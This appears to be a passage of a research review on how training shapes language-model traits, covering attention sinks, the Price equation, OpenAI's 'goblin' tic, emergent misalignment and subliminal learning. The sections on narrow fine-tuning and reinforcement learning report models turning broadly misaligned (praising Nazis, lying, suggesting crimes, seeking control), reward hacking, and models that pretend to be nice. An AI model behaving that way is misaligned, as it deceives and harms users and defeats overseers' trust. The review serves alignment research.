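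Softmax alone does not force a model to form attention sinks. In an untrained network, the attention scores are all close to zero, so the thousandth token gives the first token only about a thousandth of its attention. Even after training, Sun and colleagues' models had a sink ratio of 5.8% or less when the loss excluded the first 2,048 positions. Ran-Milo's theorem is consistent with this because it derives the sink from softmax and a task together.

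There is good evidence that attention sinks are useful given softmax. When a head should add nothing, a sink gives a lower loss than attention that adds irrelevant information, so training selects for the sink over that alternative, even though nobody intended it. The architecture explains why heads add nothing in this strange way and why the first token is such a convenient place for a sink.

Attention sinks do not seem useful in themselves, since models with a suitable gate mostly lack them and show no increase in perplexity. Barbero and colleagues propose another benefit, that attention to the first token keeps deep networks from mixing information across tokens too much. A gate that turns off heads would also reduce mixing, so this benefit need not depend on sinks either.

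Trained models can nonetheless depend on their sinks. When engineers discard old tokens to process a very long text, a model keeps working if they retain the first few. This shows that the model relies on those tokens after training, but not that a model trained without sinks would be worse.

The case that training selects for massive activations is weaker. These activations give attention heads a constant key, but Chen and colleagues' model kept its attention sinks after a change to the gradients alone removed most of the extreme values. The size of the activations also varied with weight decay and training length without a matching change in perplexity. They are more plausibly a by-product of normalization and the update rule.

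### Neurons that share features by chance

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, such as dogs and aeroplanes. This makes a network hard to interpret. The usual explanation is that a network that represents more features than it has neurons must use some neurons for more than one feature. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, by Lecomte and colleagues, shows that this can also happen by chance when there are plenty of neurons.

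A small network is trained to reproduce its input, which contains one of n features at a time, using m hidden neurons. A penalty on activity pushes each feature towards a single neuron, usually the one that happens to respond to it most at the start of training. The probability that the same neuron initially responds most to both of two given features is 1/m.

When two features, such as dogs and aeroplanes, share a neuron, the result depends on the signs of their weights. If both are positive, a dog also activates the output for aeroplanes. This raises the loss, so training pushes at least one of the features off the neuron. If dogs have a weight of 1 and aeroplanes −1, a dog pushes the aeroplane output below zero, and a ReLU sets it to zero. This causes no error, so the loss does not push either feature off the neuron.

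There are about n²/2 pairs of features, and half of the collisions have opposite signs, so the expected number of shared neurons is about n²/(4m). *Incidental polysemanticity*, the team's earlier report, describes experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons that matched this formula well. The formula predicts 64 shared neurons in a network of 256 and four in a network of 4,096, which has 16 neurons for every feature, so it takes many extra neurons to remove most of the sharing.

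The architecture allows this sharing of neurons but does not require it. Shared and separate neurons give equally low loss, and the starting weights determine which the network develops.

A reader objected that two features never appear together in this training data. If a dog and an aeroplane did appear in the same input, their effects on the shared neuron would cancel and the network would detect neither, so training would favour separating them. The team replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together, but agreed that the effect of such overlaps needs testing.

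It is also unclear how much of the sharing in large models began this way. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that features can also share neurons because their directions in a layer's activity, though entirely separate, do not line up with single neurons. Finding a neuron that responds to both dogs and aeroplanes therefore does not show why it responds to both.

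### Position preferences from the causal mask

Language models often retrieve information less reliably from the middle of a long text than from its beginning or end. The causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, may be part of the reason. The first token can influence the last one both directly and through every token in between. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a network with only attention layers, the first token's share of the total influence approaches 100% as layers are added, regardless of the text.

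That predicts a preference for the beginning but none for the end. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives both preferences by including the residual stream, which carries each token's own information forward. The table shows how much each of four tokens influences the last one in an untrained network where each token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. In the final row, each layer keeps half of a token's old vector and takes the other half from attention.

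| Network | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attention layer | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two attention layers | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Two layers with a residual stream | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

Chowdhury measured the same U-shape in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model with texts of 2,048 tokens. Rotary position encoding, which many researchers had blamed for the neglect of the middle, made almost no difference before training. The design forces this preference in the strict sense, at least for ordinary random weights, because the model has not yet been trained on any objective.

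After pretraining, the broad U-shape remained, with added peaks at the boundaries between documents. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the shape to competition between the mask and the residual stream, but takes the strength of the residual stream from trained models. Neither result shows that the trained preference comes purely from the starting state. Recent words help to predict the next one, so training would probably favour the end of the text even if the architecture did not.

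Influence over the output is also different from accuracy in finding information, as Chowdhury acknowledges, and training can work against the initial shape. The initial shape does not explain attention sinks, although Chowdhury suggests that it does. In the untrained network, the first token has more influence because many paths lead back to it, but each head still spreads its attention evenly. Sun and colleagues' models all had the same mask, yet their sink ratios ranged from 1% to 74%. The mask helps to explain why the first token becomes the sink, but whether a head needs a sink depends on the rest of the design and on the training data.

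## How rewarded behaviour carries other traits with it

Reinforcement learning can make a trait more common without rewarding the trait itself, because developers usually score a whole answer at once. If a model solves a problem correctly and adds a joke about a goblin, the update that makes the solution more likely also makes the joke more likely. Whether such jokes become more common over many updates depends on whether they tend to appear in high-scoring answers.

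### One score for every word

The basic update in reinforcement learning, called the policy gradient, uses the single score R of a finished answer to change the weights by

Δθ = η (R − b) Σₜ ∇ log P_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where b is a baseline, such as the average score of several answers to the same question. If the score is above the baseline, the update pushes up the probability of every token in the answer, and if the score is below, it pushes them all down. The factor (R − b) is the same for the step that solved the problem and for a stray comma. Deciding which parts of an answer deserve the score is known as the credit assignment problem, and this update does not solve it.

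Over many answers, most of the undeserved credit cancels out. Suppose the phrase "let me think" appears in 40% of a model's correct answers to a question and in 40% of its wrong ones. Training on the correct answers makes the phrase more likely, training on the wrong ones makes it less likely, and the average effect is zero. If the phrase appears in 60% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones, it becomes more common, even if adding it never improved an answer.

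An article by 张, *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from recursive self-improvement?"), summarises a podcast discussion in which Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. He argued that supervised fine-tuning trains a model to match every token of an example, including the irrelevant ones, while reinforcement learning tells it only whether the answer was right, so less of the training signal is irrelevant. This explains why most irrelevant habits don't get stronger under reinforcement learning, but it doesn't cover habits that happen to accompany right answers.

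The update also acts on the cognitive patterns behind the text. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) recommends describing language models in these terms, partly because such a description may match what training changes. The update does not directly strengthen or weaken a pattern that was active but affected no token. When several patterns would have led to the same rewarded action, the more salient features of the situation may determine which one is strengthened. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on over 100 sequences of tasks, tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features drove how they generalised.

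### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation that separates the effect of selection on a trait from all other changes in it. *The Price Equation Since Price* (Mann, 2025) illustrates it with a grocer who has three apples of quality 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. A shopper who takes only the best apple raises the average by 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.9. If the shopper handles all the apples roughly before choosing, and each loses 0.05, the chosen apple has a quality of 0.85. The total change of 0.35 is 0.4 from selection minus 0.05 from handling.

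In general, divide a population into groups. Let z be the value of the trait in a group and w the factor by which the group's share of the population grows or shrinks. Because the shares always add up to one, the average of w is 1. The average of the trait then changes by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

The covariance term is positive if groups with more of the trait tend to grow. The other term is the average change within groups, weighted by their growth. Biologists call it transmission because it includes differences between parents and their offspring. A parent that reproduces little contributes little to this term (Frank 2011, *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*).

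The equation follows from the definition of an average, so no experiment could refute it, and it doesn't identify causes. A positive covariance shows selection *of* a trait in Sober's sense, but establishing selection *for* the trait also requires evidence that the trait caused the success.

### A word that spreads without earning anything

Suppose a model gives four kinds of answer, and training gives playful answers twice the weight of dry ones. Words for creatures, such as "goblin", don't affect the weight.

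| Kind of answer | Share before | Weight | Share × weight | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playful, with a creature word | 0.20 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.267 |
| Playful, without | 0.30 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.400 |
| Dry, with a creature word | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.033 |
| Dry, without | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.300 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 1.50 | 1.000 |

The share of answers with a creature word rises from 25% to 30%. In the Price equation, z is 1 for answers with such a word and 0 for the others, and w is an answer's weight divided by the average weight, 1.5, which gives 4/3 for playful answers and 2/3 for dry ones. The covariance is the average of w × z minus the average of z, or 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05. The transmission term is zero because the update doesn't change whether a given answer contains a creature word.

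*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) extends the covariance term to several traits at once. The change in the traits equals the matrix of their variances and covariances multiplied by each trait's effect on w with the other traits held fixed. Here playfulness raises w by 2/3 and the creature word has no effect of its own. The covariance between the two traits is 0.20 − 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.075, so the word's frequency rises by 0.075 × 2/3 = 0.05, entirely because of playfulness. If playful and dry answers had used creature words equally often, the covariance would have been zero and the word would not have spread.

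In reinforcement learning, developers often add a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the model they started with. In the model that best balances reward against this penalty, each answer's probability is its original probability multiplied by e^(R/β), where R is the answer's reward, and then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. If playful answers earn about 0.69β more reward than other answers, their probability relative to those answers doubles. A real network only approximates this, since changing its weights to favour one answer also affects others.

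The word appears in 40% of playful answers and 10% of dry ones, so association alone could not raise its overall rate above 40%, even if training eliminated dry answers entirely. A higher rate would require a reward for the word itself or some change in how the model writes playful answers. Suppose that, while playful answers spread, the word also rises from 40% to 46% of playful answers and from 10% to 13% of dry ones. With the two styles as the groups, the transmission term is 2/3 × 0.06 + 1/3 × 0.03 = 0.05, and the word's overall rate reaches 35% of answers.

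That calculation also shows that the size of each term depends on how the analyst groups the answers, which is a weakness of the method. If the extra rise came from a reward for the word, it would count as transmission when the answers are divided into two styles, but as selection when they are divided into the four groups in the table.

### OpenAI's goblins

The best-documented real case is ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI discovered it in November 2025, when it checked for verbal tics after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but both words were still rare enough that nobody was alarmed.

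The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time the company traced it to users who had selected the Nerdy personality. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without that personality. Some of this came from the personality's instructions, which included the phrase "undercut pretension through playful use of language". But the instructions alone would not explain why the creatures became more common from one release to the next.

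OpenAI therefore used its coding agent, Codex, to compare rewards during reinforcement learning for answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to favour the answers with these words in about three-quarters of the datasets. Comparing answers to the same task was the right choice, because a policy gradient reinforces whatever distinguishes higher-scoring answers to a question from lower-scoring ones. If whimsical questions earned higher scores than sober ones, that alone would not push the model towards mentioning goblins.

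The audit is weaker evidence about what the reward responded to. In the worked example, answers with a creature word have an average weight of 1.8 and answers without one have 1.4, although the word itself adds no reward. An audit of that model would find the same pattern as OpenAI's. The company concludes that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures". If that is right, the creature words were a selected trait wherever the Nerdy reward applied. But the published figures would also fit a reward for playful writing in general, with the creature words as a by-product. Replacing "goblin" in each answer with an equally playful non-creature word, and scoring both versions, would distinguish between the two explanations.

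### The spread to ordinary answers

Only answers written under the Nerdy instructions received the Nerdy reward, but the model also mentioned the creatures in other answers. OpenAI tracked how often it mentioned them during training, with and without those instructions, and the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

Shared weights would explain this pattern. A language model computes a score for each possible next token, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If training raises the score of "goblin" by 0.69 everywhere, the word becomes about twice as likely wherever it is rare, going from 1% to roughly 2%, or from 0.01% to roughly 0.02%. A network can learn to restrict a word to certain instructions, but the Nerdy reward did not penalise using the word elsewhere.

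The spread was therefore a by-product of the Nerdy reward, whether or not that reward favoured the word itself. Ordinary answers never received the Nerdy reward, so it could not have selected among them. Other rewards could have favoured goblins in ordinary answers at the same time, but the parallel rise makes transfer the more likely explanation. Training a second model with everything but the Nerdy reward would have shown which explanation was right.

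Developers sometimes want the effects of a reward to spread. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved a model's behaviour on a broad range of alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model. The traits also improved in subject areas left out of training, and the model better resisted prompts designed to draw it into a harmful persona. Results were much weaker with other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their artificial training data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve. Truthfulness was harder to spread in some models, even with training designed for it, than the mentions of goblins that spread unintentionally from one set of instructions to another.

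### From rewarded answers to training data

Developers also reuse answers that a model generated during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which gave the creature words another way to spread. In fine-tuning, a model gets a lower loss if it learns to write "goblin" where the example has it. A word that was only a by-product of reinforcement learning can therefore become a selected trait at the next stage. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

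OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which rewarded answers contain the tic, the model produces it more often, and fine-tuning on the model's answers makes it more common still. But copying alone shouldn't make the tic more common on average. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, shows that a minimal learner retrained on its parent's output exactly follows the Wright–Fisher process, the standard model of genetic drift, in which a trait's expected share stays the same. If 1% of a model's answers mention goblins and its successor learns from 10,000 of those answers, the expected share is still 1%, with a typical random error of about 0.1 percentage points.

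The loop steadily raises the share of goblins only if something favours them in each round. The reward could do so, or developers could choose examples in which goblins are unusually common, perhaps because those examples scored well. Copying then carries the increase into the next round. Gilestro also found that adding verified real data limits drift, much as immigration does in a small population, and that the effect depends on the number of real examples, not their share of the data.

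GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality but mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, so the reward and the fine-tuning data could both have contributed, and the published account does not separate their effects. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and began to filter creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it also added an instruction to reduce mentions of goblins.

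Filtering the training data may not fully remove such a habit. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that removing examples with an unwanted trait from fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. One possible reason is that the filter misses mild forms of the trait, just as a search for "goblin" and "gremlin" would have missed mentions of pigeons.

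### Trait Selection Decomposition

OpenAI traced its models' mentions of goblins to their cause because employees noticed the odd word and someone thought to count it. A general method would measure what strengthens or weakens any given trait. On December 3, 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* announced a framework for this, called Trait Selection Decomposition. Its seven authors come from Apollo, an AI safety research organisation, and from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. They include Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the essay on behavioral selection.

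The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Its main focus is on pressures that favour misaligned traits, because developers who know the source of a trait can remove it instead of suppressing the symptoms. Arguments about these changes have so far been mostly qualitative, and the framework is also meant to provide a common way to test them. The paper reports verifying the framework empirically across reinforcement learning pipelines and models.

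Separate measurements would help in the goblin case because the number of goblin mentions combines the effects of the Nerdy reward, the transfer to ordinary answers and the fine-tuning data. If the tic came mainly from the data, removing the reward would do little to reduce it.

*PRICE-RL* applies the Price equation in an algorithm that designs biological sequences. It splits every update exactly into a selection part (g_S), which changes the weight of sequences the model already produces, and a transmission part (g_T), which moves the model towards new kinds of sequence. The algorithm steers selection's share of the update, |g_S| / (|g_S| + |g_T|), towards a target that depends on how smoothly the reward varies across possible sequences. It also uses this ratio as a warning sign of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. The split measures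 how much of an update is reweighting, but it doesn't explain why a sequence gains weight. The cause could be a feature that the reward measures or another feature that accompanies it.

### Reasoning text that does no work

Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, while the reward depends only on the answer. Some of that reasoning may not affect the answer. If a remark is equally common in successful and unsuccessful attempts, training neither strengthens nor weakens it on average. A remark that appears in every attempt has no variance, so its covariance with reward is zero. Either kind can survive any amount of training unless something discourages it, such as a penalty for length. Chance differences between batches can also make a remark more or less common. If eight of sixteen attempts succeed and six contain the remark, it might by chance appear in four of the successes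 and two of the failures. The update then strengthens it, and the next batch may weaken it.

Evidence on how much reasoning is unnecessary comes mostly from small models. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues observe in *Selection-Based Structured Reasoning* that small agents working with images and text can produce long reasoning that does little to guide their next action. They replaced the free text with a choice among prewritten sentences for needs such as looking up a missing fact or inspecting a detail of an image. This cut reasoning time per turn by over 90%, and performance remained competitive on seven search benchmarks.

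Free-form reasoning was therefore mostly unnecessary for those tasks. But Zhu and colleagues trained their models to work in the new way, so the results don't show that the ordinary models' answers didn't depend on their reasoning, or that reinforcement learning had preserved useless text. Apparent filler can also help a model, since every extra token gives it another round of computation before it answers.

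Reasoning that leads to a correct solution can contain more troubling things than filler. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, an essay on reinforcement learning, cites evidence that training a model on correct solutions can increase reward hacking if the reasoning behind them dwells on possible exploits. Filtering for correct solutions leaves those thoughts in the training data, so training makes them more likely too.

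### Reward acts on what a model tries

The Price equation also shows why a reward cannot directly strengthen behaviour that a model never tries. If answers with some trait get 1 + s times the weight of the others, and a share p of answers have it, the share grows by

Δp = s p (1 − p) / (1 + sp).

This is zero when p is 0, however large s is. If one answer in a thousand has the trait and such answers get double weight, the first round raises the share to only about two in a thousand.

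Real training runs sample a limited number of answers. Samyani and Jozdien's run had 100 steps and sampled 16 answers to each of 32 prompts per step, for a total of 51,200 answers. A behaviour the model shows once in a thousand answers would appear about 51 times. One it shows once in a million would have about a 5% chance of appearing at all, so its reward would hardly matter.

Exploration limits which behaviours training can select directly, but training can still reach behaviour that the model rarely or never tries at first. Rewarding an easy version of a skill may make a harder version common enough to sample. Changes to shared weights can also affect behaviour that no reward has scored, as when mentions of goblins spread to ordinary answers.

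Selection can also use up the variety on which it depends. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives equations for reinforcement learning similar to the replicator equation of evolutionary theory,

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ (fᵢ − f̄),

in which a strategy's share pᵢ grows only if its success fᵢ is above the average f̄. A correct strategy can therefore lose ground if it is less general than its rivals. Take two equally common strategies that solve 90% and 60% of a set of problems. If every round multiplies each strategy's share by its success rate, the weaker one falls from 50% to 40% after one round and to 12% after five. This does little harm if the stronger strategy solves everything the weaker one does. If some problems yield only to the weaker strategy, the model may stop trying it before training has taught it when to use it.

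Stories seem to become less varied as well. In the podcast that 张 summarises, John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said that models trained with reinforcement learning keep reusing the same themes and character names. A reward for good stories could cause this without favouring any particular name, if one name was common in the stories that scored well.

The essay on exploration extends the argument to motives, meaning broad internal features that shape how a model behaves across many situations. A model that is being nice and one that is only pretending can take the same actions in training and earn the same reward. Reward then does not covary with the motive, so selection cannot act on it. The motives a model ends up with depend instead on which ones were active when it found its rewarded actions. The essay proposes influencing those motives, for example through the instructions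 a model receives during training. It argues that the reward would put little pressure on a model to undo such a change, since the model could still earn full reward.

This is plausible if the motives really do lead to the same answers, but even a slight difference in reward would accumulate over a long run. If the advantage were only 1% instead of double weight, a motive behind one answer in a hundred would be behind half of them after about 460 rounds. The essay also concedes that a model might learn to describe its motives in friendly terms while something else drove its actions, and that existing experiments do not separate the effect of changing a model's motives from that of changing the actions it tries. Reward does not reliably create a motive to seek reward, either. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, looked for this effect in Olmo 3, an open model, and could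 not reproduce what Apollo Research and OpenAI had reported.

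## Narrow training and distillation that change unrelated traits

A reward for one ChatGPT personality caused mentions of goblins to spread to answers that the reward was not used to score. Narrow training can also change more serious traits. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment. Later experiments used narrow training to make models more honest, or passed one model's preference for certain animals to another through lists of numbers. In all of these cases, the training data did not specify how the model should behave outside the narrow task.

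### Insecure code and its controls

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes the original data as 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck.

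Betley's team also built control datasets. One contained secure code, which *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) later reused alongside the insecure set. In another, users asked for insecure code for educational purposes. Neither control made models misaligned in the original tests. The educational one is more informative because it also trains models to write insecure code, but for an innocent reason.

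Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. For each subject, they wrote 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked how to make money quickly.

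Even after such training, most answers are usually harmless. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, reports baseline rates of misaligned answers of 9.5% to 23.5% for three open models trained on bad medical advice. Another language model judged the models' answers to eight open-ended questions.

### A persona that fits the data

A popular explanation is that training shifts the model's persona. In pretraining, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of people and characters. Fine-tuning on insecure code could make the model act more like the characters who would write such code, and those characters also behave badly in other situations.

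To see how this could happen, suppose a model chooses among three characters and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule after each example of flawed code.

| Character | Chance of writing flawed code | Probability before training | Probability after five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful everywhere | 5% | 98.9% | 0.005% |
| Malicious everywhere | 90% | 1% | 90.9% |
| Malicious only in code | 90% | 0.1% | 9.1% |

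The examples almost rule out the helpful character, but even after 6,000 of them, the malicious character would still be ten times as likely as the narrow one, as it was at the start. If the users in the examples asked for flawed code for a class, the helpful character would write it too, so the examples would barely change the probabilities.

On this account, training favored the malicious persona over the helpful one because it predicts the training answers better, but did not favor it over the narrow rule, which predicts them equally well. Misaligned answers to questions about money or history are by-products, because the loss was never computed on such answers.

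Real fine-tuning does not compare a list of characters, so the calculation only illustrates the idea. There is some evidence that training reaches the broad rule more easily. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues in which general misalignment was a more efficient and more stable solution than misalignment confined to one subject. Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. They suggest that training drew on a concept the model already had, since a reward carries far less information than an example to copy.

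They looked for that concept inside GPT-4o. Out of 2.1 million internal features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on wrong answers, then tested the effect of strengthening or weakening each one. Strengthening the most effective feature, which they named "toxic persona", made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and traced them to web texts about villains and domination. These interventions are good evidence that such features influence the behaviour, but they do not explain why training strengthened a general feature instead of one confined to code.

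### Misalignment that depends on context

Adding harmless examples to the training data can leave a model misaligned in fewer situations. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the researchers asked for each answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code.

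In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational control also gave misaligned answers when the test questions included cues from the training requests.

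These models had learned something broader than a rule like "write insecure code". They behaved badly on many subjects, but only in contexts that resembled the bad examples. The harmless examples had made a malicious persona unlikely in other contexts.

Saxena found the same pattern without any harmless examples. Every training example contained bad medical advice, and every request asked for the response inside a pair of tags. "Give harmful answers" and "give harmful answers when asked for tags" fit these data equally well. The three models mostly learned the second rule. They gave misaligned answers 12.2% to 22.8% of the time when a question asked for the tags, and at most 1.0% of the time when it did not. The difference was smaller with risky financial advice, where 6.25% to 16.25% of answers were misaligned even when the question did not ask for the tags. So the inductive bias of these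 models does not always favour the broadest rule that fits the data.

### Training dynamics, model priors and data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from similar cases. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal activity on each test prompt was from its average activity on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

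The correlation overstates how well anyone could predict a single answer, because it compares averages over groups of up to 20 prompts. When Zhang and colleagues used the model's activity before fine-tuning to predict scores for individual questions, their predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation.

Li and colleagues also rewrote the same content in different formats, for example turning bad medical advice into a Python function that returned the wrong answer. Advice caused more misalignment than code with the same content, and the average drop between formats was 52.5%. The internal direction associated with misalignment was similar in models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice, but the direction from insecure code bore almost no similarity to the medical one. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned.

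This is strong evidence against the idea that every dataset switches the model completely to the same evil persona. It fits a weaker version of the persona account, in which training strengthens features of bad characters mainly in contexts that resemble the training data. Wang and colleagues found consistent features across nine fine-tuned models, but most of those models were trained on advice, the format in which Li and colleagues also found similar directions.

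Zhang and colleagues tested whether the course of training affects misalignment. Misalignment generally increased as the loss on the narrow data fell. They then varied the learning-rate schedule, hoping to find a solution that fit the data equally well but was less misaligned elsewhere. No schedule gave a meaningfully better result. The runs may all have reached the same solution, so a different optimizer might still find another one.

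The model's earlier training matters too. After narrow fine-tuning, the models' scores on individual questions correlated at about 0.3 with those of the pretrained model, which had no safety training. Some of the bad behaviour may therefore come from losing safety training rather than from learning a malicious rule. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions. Even the most upvoted answers caused some misalignment, though the most downvoted caused more. Lost safety training cannot be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests.

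### Problems of measurement

Wang and colleagues reported that 200 harmless examples were enough to repair a model trained on insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. About 40 safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

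Their result shows that a claim of quick repair needs a control for answer length. It does not cast doubt on emergent misalignment itself, which they reproduced, or directly refute the OpenAI result, which used a different model and different data. A claim of repair also needs tests in the original training context. Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned models on 10,000 helpful conversations, and the models still gave misaligned answers when a prompt contained cues from the insecure code.

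Models with nearly the same overall misalignment score can misbehave in very different ways. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* by fine-tuning eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measuring eight behaviours separately, including deception, flattery, discrimination and hostility to humans. Earlier, Wang and colleagues noticed that models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice recommended harmful actions.

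Nearly all the datasets had a matched control with the same prompts and good answers. These controls produced almost no misalignment, so the test questions alone did not cause it. But Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of the differences between individual models could be due to the random seed. The overall finding still makes it hard to explain every case by the strength of one persona.

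### Training on good behaviour

The OpenAI experiment that Samyani and Jozdien repeated went in the opposite direction. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, wrote realistic conversations in which a model had to show traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about serious risks. They used these conversations for 5% of a model's reinforcement learning and standard tasks for the rest. They trained a comparison model on standard tasks alone, using the same amount of computing power.

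The first model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. Many of the evaluations measured honesty or deception, which the new reward targeted, so some of the improvement is unsurprising.

A stricter test rewarded good behaviour only in conversations about health. The model improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including one for cheating on programming tasks. It shared the other 95% of its training data with the comparison model, so the difference came from the health conversations. In those conversations, a model would earn the same reward by following the rule "be honest about health" or the rule "be honest", and training moved the model at least partly towards the broader rule. Its better conduct in programming is a by-product of the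 health reward, though one that developers would welcome.

It is less clear that the model acquired a single good persona. Jagadeesh and colleagues also compared scores on many alignment evaluations across OpenAI's models and found an average correlation of 0.107 between evaluations. This was more than chance would produce, but a model that does well on one evaluation is only slightly more likely to do well on another.

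The trained model also resisted later training on bad medical advice better than a model trained without reinforcement learning. Standard reinforcement learning might have given some of the same protection, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the beneficial traits. Samyani and Jozdien got weaker results with most open models, so it is also unclear how widely the method works.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

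In distillation, developers train a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 that a student can acquire traits that do not appear in its training data, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers also came to prefer owls.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used the same procedure with open models. The teacher was a copy of the student with an added instruction such as "You love cats." The researchers removed visible references to the trait from the teacher's output, trained the student on 10,000 examples and asked it 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

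The instruction works much like adding a fixed vector to the teacher's internal activity. This vector changes which animals the teacher prefers and slightly changes the numbers it writes. Learning a similar vector helps the student predict those numbers and also gives it the preference. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference transferred. Traits that the vector could not produce in the original model, such as a love of raccoons, did not transfer either.

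The student's loss scored only the numbers, so the preference is a linked trait and not a selected one.

Subliminal learning occurs in some models and settings but not all. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the original finding for Qwen2.5-7B, though some effects differed in size. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models when the teacher's preference came from an instruction. Skills can also transfer. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters answered unrelated questions, and a student trained on those answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters.

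### Why a small step cannot lead away from the teacher

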